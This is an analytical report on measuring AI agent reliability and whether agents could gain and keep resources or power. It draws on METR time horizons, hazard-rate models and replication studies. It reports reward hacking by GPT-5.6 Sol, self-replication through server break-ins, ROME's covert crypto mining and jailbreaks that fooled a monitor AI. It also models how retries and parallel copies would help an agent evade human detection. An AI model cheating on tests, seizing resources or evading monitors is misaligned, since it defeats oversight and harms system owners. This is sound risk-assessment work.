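A few tasks can change a leading model's horizon by hours. Most of METR's older tasks are private, but some have public descriptions and solutions. When METR excluded the public ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40% difference equals almost three months of progress.

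Cheating has caused far larger uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

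Its 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Leaving the runs out did not solve the problem, because excluding them removed attempts at several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

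The usual rule of counting exploits as failures makes sense for estimating how much honest work a model can do. It may understate what the model could do when trying to gain resources or power, where breaking the rules is part of the method. But counting every exploit as a success would overstate this ability, since finding a flaw in a test is often easier than doing the task, and most resources worth taking are better protected than a benchmark's answer file. METR also cautioned that its prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so cheating rates, and the horizons that depend on them, reflect the test as well as the model.

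OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication because METR had received confidential information. This is some reason to be cautious about what the summary leaves out, though the published result was not flattering.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

In Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. This matters particularly for high-reliability horizons, because the 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 were still in that range in 2025, at 20 and 25 minutes. A modest improvement in a model could move its 80% horizon across much of the range, so growth up to 25 minutes probably exaggerated how fast agents were becoming dependable. The later rise from 25 minutes to three hours is mostly outside the range and harder to dismiss.

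The reanalysis changes little for the newest models it covers. Its improvements over METR's method come mainly from models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks and rescaled those scores to match METR's units, which produced a plot almost identical to METR's own. Their work therefore supports the overall trend.

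They are more sceptical about extending the trend to longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans beyond 30 hours, the upper limit of the tasks they studied. If 200-hour tasks are only slightly harder for an agent than 40-hour ones, horizons could jump past 200 hours without much improvement in the agent. Horizons could instead stall if 200-hour tasks require an ability that shorter tasks do not. METR's straight-line extrapolation to July 2027 assumes neither will happen.

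METR reached a compatible conclusion in its own reanalysis in March, using different methods. It tried curves with thicker tails, averages that assume no particular curve, and a model of success as survival over time. For Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The choice of tasks mattered more, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

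If horizons double every 3.6 months, a twofold error in measuring them shifts a forecast date by 3.6 months. So none of these statistical problems would add years to the safety margin unless the trend breaks. A stronger reason to expect a longer margin is that agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

### Success rates on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports how often agents completed real research tasks from OpenAI staff without help. According to The Rundown AI, the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

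These rates imply far shorter horizons than METR's. If the tasks in each band take the geometric mean of its limits, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with roughly 40 hours on METR's new tasks. The fitted 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. In March, the 50% horizon was 51 minutes and the 80% horizon was 13 minutes. On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, but the 80% horizon grew only slightly.

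The 80% figures are fragile because they come from drawing a curve through two points and extending it to much shorter tasks. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. The lower success rate raises the estimate because it makes the curve steeper.

A separate calculation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a similar answer. Naam compared horizons projected from benchmarks against OpenAI's data and figures Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The projected 80% horizon for September 1 was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either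 the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

The ratio of 133 overstates the gap between METR's tasks and real work. It relies on Naam's projection of a 26.7-hour 80% horizon, which was converted into METR's units from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. A model with that 80% horizon would normally have a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours, but METR's November measurements were closer to 40 hours. Naam also compares each company's figure with a projection for the same model, which gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These smaller ratios are more plausible because they fit an 80% horizon of six to eight hours on METR's tasks, though they still leave a large gap.

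Several features of real work could explain it. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. Real research also mixes different kinds of jobs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. Averaging over such a mixture produces a shallow curve, because agents nearly always fail at some tasks, even short ones. The 80% horizon for the mixture will therefore be low even if the agents are very dependable at some of the jobs.

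Tests on office work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (early 2026) gives more general evidence for slow growth. Its central finding is that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Besides average success rate, it measures whether agents behave consistently between runs, cope with small changes to a task, fail predictably and avoid severe errors. The finding is compatible with METR's data, because if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same, agents can take on longer tasks without becoming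 any less erratic near the limit of what they can do. But several newer generations of models have since replaced the ones it tested. And even if consistency improves slowly, agents can become reliable at a given task once they can handle much longer ones.

### Replies to the case for slower growth

Some of the tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible because a dataset is missing, the agent lacks a permission, or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark designers remove such tasks. When METR expanded its task set, for instance, it removed 15 tasks, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. OpenAI's staff have no reason to screen their tasks this way before asking an agent for help.

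Impossible tasks depress the 80% horizon most. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 80%, so its measured 80% horizon could be close to zero. Correcting OpenAI's rates for different shares of impossible tasks, assumed to be the same at every length, gives the following estimates for March and October:

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | Doubling time | 80% horizon | Doubling time |
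|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

The reply therefore changes the estimated growth rate much more than the estimated current level. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon on real work has been doubling almost as fast as on METR's tasks, and the apparent stagnation of the 80% horizon largely disappears. But the 80% horizon is still 44 minutes, about a tenth of the eight hours estimated from METR's tasks. Impossible tasks would have to make up far more than a fifth of the total to explain that gap alone, and OpenAI's 79% success rate on checking training runs limits how common they can be in at least that kind of work.

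Changes in what researchers delegate also make the trend harder to interpret. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement could come from better choices about what to delegate, which would make the true growth slower than the figures suggest. Growth could also be faster than they suggest, since a four-hour task in October may have been less routine than one in March. OpenAI's researchers were also running more agents. Daily running time had increased elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Researchers with spare agents can try tasks that are unlikely to succeed, which lowers the success rate even if the agents have not become worse.

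Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would separate these effects. METR's benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks, but they are tidier than most real work. OpenAI's data come from real work, but the tasks differ from model to model. Neither source alone can give a trustworthy growth rate for high-reliability work.

Another possible answer to Naam is that companies differ. His case depends on OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence for this. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, whereas OpenAI counted tasks that agents finished alone. The rise could also reflect changes in how Anthropic's staff work, and Claude supplied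 some of the ratings behind the estimate.

Naam replies that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for withholding the best evidence from METR's assessment. The objection is fair, since an unpublished success rate cannot support a claim that Anthropic's agents are more dependable. Hong's results are also evidence against the models Anthropic sells having a very large lead on messy work, because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the six models that failed to meet Epoch's standard. The results do not rule out a lead for Anthropic's internal models, which matter more for the safety margin.

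## How reliable an acquisitive strategy would have to be

The safety margin depends on both how reliable agents are and how reliable they need to be, which varies widely between acquisitive strategies. If a plan takes 10,000 actions and one wrong action ruins it, an agent needs a 99.993% chance of getting each action right to have an even chance of completing the plan. If the agent can try again after a failure, succeeding once in twenty attempts may be enough. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated in November 2026, agents will reach a 5% success rate on a given task roughly two and a half to four years before they reach 99%.

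### Constant and falling hazard rates

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* assumes a constant hazard rate throughout a task, so an agent that has worked for ten hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started. The 50% horizon h then works like a radioactive half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), as in the earlier cost calculation.

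Ord thought this plausible because a long task contains many subtasks, and failing any one can end the attempt. The model fit METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, though Ord did not test this formally.

Under a constant hazard, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, close to METR's estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview, would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

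Gus Hamilton's reanalysis used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times. With its shape parameter k (written κ earlier), the chance of completing the task becomes 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1, as it does for ageing machinery. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for agents and lower still for people, at about 0.37.

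In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant-hazard model was probably wrong. The better fit alone did not persuade Ord, since an extra parameter always improves the fit, but k was also significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put the typical value for agents at about 0.6 and said it had changed little over the years. Newer models had improved by failing less at every stage of a task.

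The table applies several curves to the same agent, which has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The logistic row uses METR's formula for the horizon at any success rate p, h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), and assumes an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
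| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6% |
| Falling hazard at the human value (k = 0.37) | 45 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve | 3.2 hours | 4.6 minutes | 12% |

A falling hazard makes dependable work rarer but very long successes more likely. With k at 0.6, the agent is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute, yet it completes a month of work about 65 times as often as it would under a constant hazard. A falling hazard therefore extends the safety margin if accumulation requires dependable work, but shortens it if one long success is enough.

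The same curves determine how many doublings of the time horizon separate one success rate from another. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the hazard is constant, agents reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they reach 50%. With k at 0.6, the delay is about three years. Agents reach a 5% success rate about eight months before 50% under a constant hazard, and about 13 months before with k at 0.6. These intervals assume that k stays the same as horizons grow.

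### Why the data fit several curves

The Weibull and logistic curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon and diverge at the extremes, where METR has the least evidence. In the comparison Ord described, the 99% horizon was one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. The logistic fitted slightly better, but Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull as more plausible before considering the fit. When METR tested the curves on tasks it had left out of the fit, the Weibull did about as well as most versions of the logistic.

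METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The last column of the table is no more reliable, because METR's older task set contains nothing longer than 30 hours.

More data of the same kind would not settle whether the hazard really falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of one hour on the hard half of tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. The average hazard drops from 27% in the first hour to about 4% an hour after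 the eighth, even though the hazard on each task stays constant, because nearly all the longer successes come from the easy tasks.

Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, or equally from tasks on which the hazard rises. Even if METR measured such a curve perfectly, it couldn't tell from the curve which kind of task produced it.

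Running the same task twice provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If k is 0.6, the equivalent task is 3.2 times as long, and if k is 2, it is only 1.4 times as long. So the more often two runs agree, the higher k must be.

Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, runs from separate batches gave values of k between about 2.3 and 4.1, which would mean a rising hazard. The result was weaker on METR's expanded task set, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method assumes that runs on the same task are independent of each other and that the spread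 of difficulty is the same at every task length, and neither assumption can be verified from METR's data.

For a single plan, it matters a great deal whether the hazard rises or falls over time. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing a 16-hour plan. If the plan were extended to 32 hours, its chance of completing it would be 35% with a k of 0.6, 25% with a k of 1 and only 2% with a k of 2.5. A 6% success rate on 160-hour tasks may therefore be an average over a few plans that the agent usually completes and many that it almost never does.

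Zhao interprets a k above 1 in two ways. Errors may build up during a task, or difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. METR never observes one task at several lengths, so its measure of length also reflects difficulty. Accumulating resources or power could take a long time without being hard. Renewing a server every week for a year, for example, is a series of short, similar tasks, whereas outlasting a determined investigator for a week is shorter but probably much harder.

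*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated task length from difficulty by making every step the same. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then asked for a running total of those numbers as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers traced part of this decline to the effect described above, in which one error makes later ones more likely, by planting mistakes in earlier answers.

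This effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, could carry out 432. So by 2025, one cause of a rising hazard was mostly gone from the strongest reasoning models, at least on tasks this simple.

### One success or an unbroken run

An agent has to be much more reliable to keep a resource than to gain it, because it can gain the resource by succeeding once but has to keep succeeding to hold on to it.

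The earlier formula for an agent working in secret applies to gaining a resource. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d. Otherwise the agent tries again from the same position, so its chance P of eventual success satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success per attempt | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
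| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 71% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% |

An agent is more likely than not to succeed eventually when its odds of success on each attempt, p/(1 − p), are greater than d, the share of failures that end the campaign. If half of all failures end the campaign, the agent needs a success rate above 33%. If one in ten does, it needs about 9%, and if one in a hundred does, about 1%. No single level of reliability makes agents safe, because the success rate an agent needs falls as failures become less likely to end the campaign.

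The chance of eventual success depends heavily on the shape of the hazard curve, which is uncertain. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon attempting the 160-hour plan, where one failure in ten ends the campaign, that chance is about 1% under a constant hazard and 40% with k at 0.6.

Keeping a resource is closer to the unbroken chain, in which every step must succeed. If an agent has to renew its access every week and loses it after one missed renewal, a 95% weekly success rate gives it a 7% chance of keeping access for a year. A 99% rate gives it a 59% chance. The agent therefore needs high reliability, though perhaps only on a short task. If each renewal would take a person five minutes, the task is within the 99% horizon of the agent with a 16-hour 50% horizon under a constant hazard, but far beyond it if k is 0.6. For an agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon, about where METR's newest measurements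 stand, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes under a constant hazard and two minutes if k is 0.6, which is still too short for the renewal.

An agent that can complete a task once may still fail it on other attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked that the agent had made every required change to the records and no others. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of single attempts. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% of them every time. An agent like this would be far better at gaining access to a system, if one success is enough, than at keeping that access, if it has to succeed every time.

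### Attempts that fail together

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If each attempt had independently had a 66.5% chance of success, it would have passed all 20 on about 0.03% of the tasks.

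METR found the same pattern in GPT-5's results near its horizon, which split about evenly between constant success, constant failure and a mixture. Suppose plans for acquiring a resource divide in the same way, and the agent has an even chance on each attempt at the variable ones. Its average success rate is 50%, and with d at 0.1, the formula for independent attempts gives a 91% chance of eventual success. With this split, however, the chance is 64%, because a third of the plans fail however often the agent tries them. Even with no risk of being stopped, it would be 67%.

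Correlation between attempts can matter even more for an agent that rarely succeeds. If a 5% success rate means that one plan in twenty always works and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen plan leaves the chance of success at 5%. Changing plans after each failure brings it back up to 34% (with d at 0.1), if the plans fail for different reasons. If they all fail because the agent lacks one ability, such as opening a bank account, the protection would disappear all at once when the agent gained that ability.

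Correlation between trials makes retries less useful but long runs of success more likely. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves both effects for trials that share some hidden source of variation. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successful runs instead of one shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, which is less than five months of progress at recent rates of growth. An agent that has found a routine that works may therefore find it much easier to repeat every week than a calculation assuming independent steps would suggest.

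Consistent and erratic agents are therefore suited to different parts of an acquisitive strategy. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Claude Opus model passed six tasks every time, passed 11 only some of the time, and never passed the other eight. A Gemini model passed no task every time, but it passed 19 at least once, compared with 17 for Opus. The erratic model would have the better chance of succeeding at least once in gaining resources, while the consistent one would be more likely to keep what it gained. The earlier finding that many failures on long tasks vary from run to run is therefore reassuring mainly about whether agents could hold resources.

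"Never" in these results also means only that the agent did not succeed in a handful of runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding model failed every run on 59% of 263 tasks, and notes that a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. With six runs, METR's current practice, that chance is 53%. A 10% success rate is close to useless to an employer, but it gives an agent that can keep retrying a 92% chance of eventual success if one failure in a hundred prevents further attempts.

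Some failures persist across repeated attempts. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of about 3,000 command-line tasks based on scientific software. The tasks covered 46 families of software, and the model solved none of the tasks in 20 of them. A weakness shared across a whole family of tasks is much better evidence of protection than one task that went unsolved in six or eight runs.

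### Parallel copies

An agent with enough computing power can partly make up for a lack of skill by making many attempts at once. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 separate attempts at each command-line task. The small model Tmax-9B solved 55% of one set of tasks on a single attempt and 84% at least once in 32 attempts. The stronger GLM-5.2 solved 73% on a single attempt, less than Tmax-9B solved in 32, but it was eight points ahead when both had 32 attempts.

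Each of those attempts ran in a fresh copy of the environment, so no failure could affect another attempt. An agent trying to take resources in the real world would usually have to share its environment with its copies. Suppose 20 copies each have an independent 5% chance of success, and people notice a tenth of failures. If noticing a failure doesn't affect the other copies, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If people respond to any failure they notice by shutting down every copy, including any that succeeded, the chance drops to 9%.

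In that second case, launching more copies can lower the agent's chance of success. Eight copies would be best, with a 16% chance, but a single agent making one attempt at a time would have a 34% chance because it can stop as soon as it succeeds. Parallel copies help an agent most when people treat each incident as an isolated fault.

Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. In *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing security flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of 250 tasks at least once in four attempts. Two other leading models, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, each did about as well. Together, the three solved 226, including 28 of the 52 that Opus 5.5 never solved. An agent that could use other companies' models would gain more from them than from extra copies of itself. The Codex session that kept Google's Gemini in reserve showed that some agents already know how to do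 this.

### Recovery from errors

An agent can make mistakes and still complete an unbroken run if it can repair them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. They identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. The rate varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from about two thirds of its errors on desktop tasks, while GPT-5, using a different scaffold, recovered from only a third of its errors on web tasks.

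In the simple chain model, an agent that recovers from half of its errors can complete twice as many steps at a given level of reliability. But METR's horizons already include whatever recovery the agents managed, so a forecast based on them would count recovery twice if it added a separate allowance for it. Recovery would change the forecast only if it were easier or harder when accumulating resources and power than on METR's tasks.

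Mistakes may well be harder to recover from when they produce no clear signal. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated world that persists as they act, reports that most of them eventually recovered from explicit error messages, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when a job had several stages and they got no signal that they had missed one. An agent whose password or payment is rejected has a clear signal to try something else, but it gets no such signal when a security team grows suspicious, and by the time it loses access it may be too late to fix whatever gave it away.

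Smaller models recover from errors much less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. The tasks and definitions differ from Duan and colleagues', so the gap between the two studies does not measure the effect of model size. Still, a model small enough to run on cheap stolen hardware would probably have more trouble sustaining a long operation than the figures for leading models suggest.

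### Gains that outlast a failed attempt

Benchmarks usually score an unfinished task as a failure, but an agent can fail at its overall plan and still keep something it gained on the way. Qwen3.8-Max's failed runs on the scientific software tasks still passed 75.4% of the hidden checks on average. Partial success does not always yield part of a resource, since an agent gets no money from a bank account it cannot open. But a stolen key, a working email account or notes about a network remain useful after the attempt fails.

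Accumulation then depends on how quickly agents gain resources compared with how quickly people remove them. Suppose agents make 100 attempts a week to gain access to separate systems, and 5% succeed. If people find and remove a tenth of that access each week, the agents' holdings level off at about 50 systems. If people remove half, the figure is about ten. Raising the success rate to 10% would double either figure, but so would making twice as many attempts at the old rate. The agents in this example can accumulate access without completing long tasks or succeeding every time.

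The result depends on people finding each gain separately. If finding one compromised system leads them to all the others, the agents lose everything with each discovery. If this happened in one week out of five on average, the agents would have only about a 1% chance of going 20 weeks without losing everything, however good they were at breaking into individual systems.

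## Whether failures fall on benign steps or acquisitive ones

An agent's success rate on ordinary work measures the safety margin only if the agent fails about as often at the steps needed to gain and keep resources. METR's time horizons come from tasks that somebody assigned and wanted done. They would make an agent look too safe if it were much better at stealing a password than at building a website, and too dangerous if it were much worse at hiding from investigators than at fixing bugs.

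Suppose an agent gets 99% of benign steps right, and a single error ruins the whole operation. The table compares a theft that takes ten acquisitive steps with a longer operation that takes the same ten plus 90 benign ones.

| Success per acquisitive step | Ten-step theft | Hundred-step operation |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 80% | 11% | 4% |

Being unusually good at theft barely improves an agent's chance of completing the longer operation, because it still fails at the benign steps. If the agent is bad at the acquisitive steps, both plans fail.

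Acquisitive steps differ from benign ones in lacking permission, but the technique can be the same. An agent can use the same commands to copy a large file to a server whether the owner has agreed to it or the agent has broken in. So there is no general reason to expect an agent to be less skilled at acquisitive steps. It might still fail at them more often because somebody is trying to stop it, because its training leads it to refuse, or because it cannot tell whether it is succeeding. How much each obstacle matters depends on whether the agent is trying to gain access, gain money or compute, keep them, stay unnoticed or expand.

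### Gaining access

Breaking into weakly defended computers is one of the things leading agents do best. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server through a flawed web application, take its login details and install a working copy of a language model there. The open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

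The researchers, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, recorded how far each run got. These are the shares for five of the models, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Runs | Full control of the server | Copied the files | Launched the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
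| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Where the agents failed depended on the model. The three Claude models failed 72 times, and 71 of those failures came after the agent already had full control of the server. They failed at moving files and setting up software, which is ordinary system administration. Qwen3.6-27B failed more often at the break-in, which accounted for 20 of its 32 failed runs.

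The near-perfect break-in rates apply only to easy targets. Each application had a single flaw, lacked defences such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also gave the agents the target's address.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has set harder tests of the same skill. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. Skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses has grown about as fast as skill at ordinary programming.

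Agents may even be more reliable at breaking into systems than at other tasks. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. METR estimated an early version's 80% horizon on METR's own tasks at about three hours. The comparison is loose because the model versions differed and AISI had few human completion times for those six tasks, but it doesn't suggest that agents are especially unreliable at breaking in.

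### Gaining money and compute

AISI built RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources such as money and compute, obtaining a model's weights (the files that make up the model), installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard doesn't require much reliability, because an agent that succeeded only 7% of the time would meet it if the attempts were independent.

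AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and that by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to copy a model onto new computers and keep access to them.

These results seem to conflict with METR's $5,000 test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four runs. Much of the conflict comes from what counts as getting money in each test. RepliBench includes simplified versions of single transactions, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying compute from a cloud provider. In METR's test, the agent had to find something that strangers would pay for.

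Agents have also done badly at running a business that someone else set up. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to 80,000 Hours, the agent ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

Nobody had forbidden either agent to make money, so they failed at the benign work of trading, not because the task was acquisitive. This offers some reassurance about an agent that would have to support itself financially. But four failures in a row are less reassuring than they might seem, because an agent that made money half the time would still fail four times in a row about 6% of the time.

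An agent that steals computing power can make money without customers. ROME, the agent that diverted training hardware to cryptocurrency mining, could in principle have done this. Mining requires installing and running programs, and *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper by ROME's developers, describes a training system well suited to teaching those skills. Each task came with a working software environment and automatic tests of the result, so the agent could practise with immediate feedback.

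The incident is weak evidence about reliability. ROME was already running on the hardware it misused, so it did not have to break in, and one known case is not enough to estimate a success rate. To profit from the diverted computing power, the agent would also have to control the proceeds and find a way to spend them.

Some people are making the financial steps easier by giving agents permission to take them. AISI examined more than 1,000 finance-related connectors, the software that links agents to outside services, published up to July 2025. A growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. An agent with that access could misuse an existing account without having to open one first.

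### Keeping access

In 2025, models did worst in the RepliBench areas that matter most for holding on to resources, and they have since improved greatly in one of them. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy about five times as often as Opus 4.5, which was released only three months earlier. Among runs that launched a copy, the copy answered questions in 23% of Opus 4.5's runs and 85% of Opus 4.6's.

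After installing a copy of itself, a model must keep that copy running. Air and colleagues' experiment did not test this. Nobody searched for the copies, changed the passwords or shut down the servers, and a run counted as successful once the new copy answered. AISI did test persistence, but in simplified form. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to.

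METR's judgment in early 2026 that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust is therefore the best evidence on this step, despite its age.

### Staying unnoticed

Agents have looked weakest at hiding from people. METR tested the companies' internal models and found that they performed much worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgment or the ability to predict an opponent's actions.

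The technical part of hiding was sometimes easy. David Rein, METR's tester inside Anthropic, found that very basic jailbreaks (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) worked reliably against the AI that monitored the company's agents, even when the monitor was warned about the trick. But according to 80,000 Hours, the agents were terrible at using jailbreaks even when Rein guided them. They could write such text, but they lacked a good idea of how the monitor would respond to it.

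An accident at AISI in July 2026 showed the same unevenness outside a simulation. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise as part of a larger test of several models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs in total, ten of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, a summary of the findings by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

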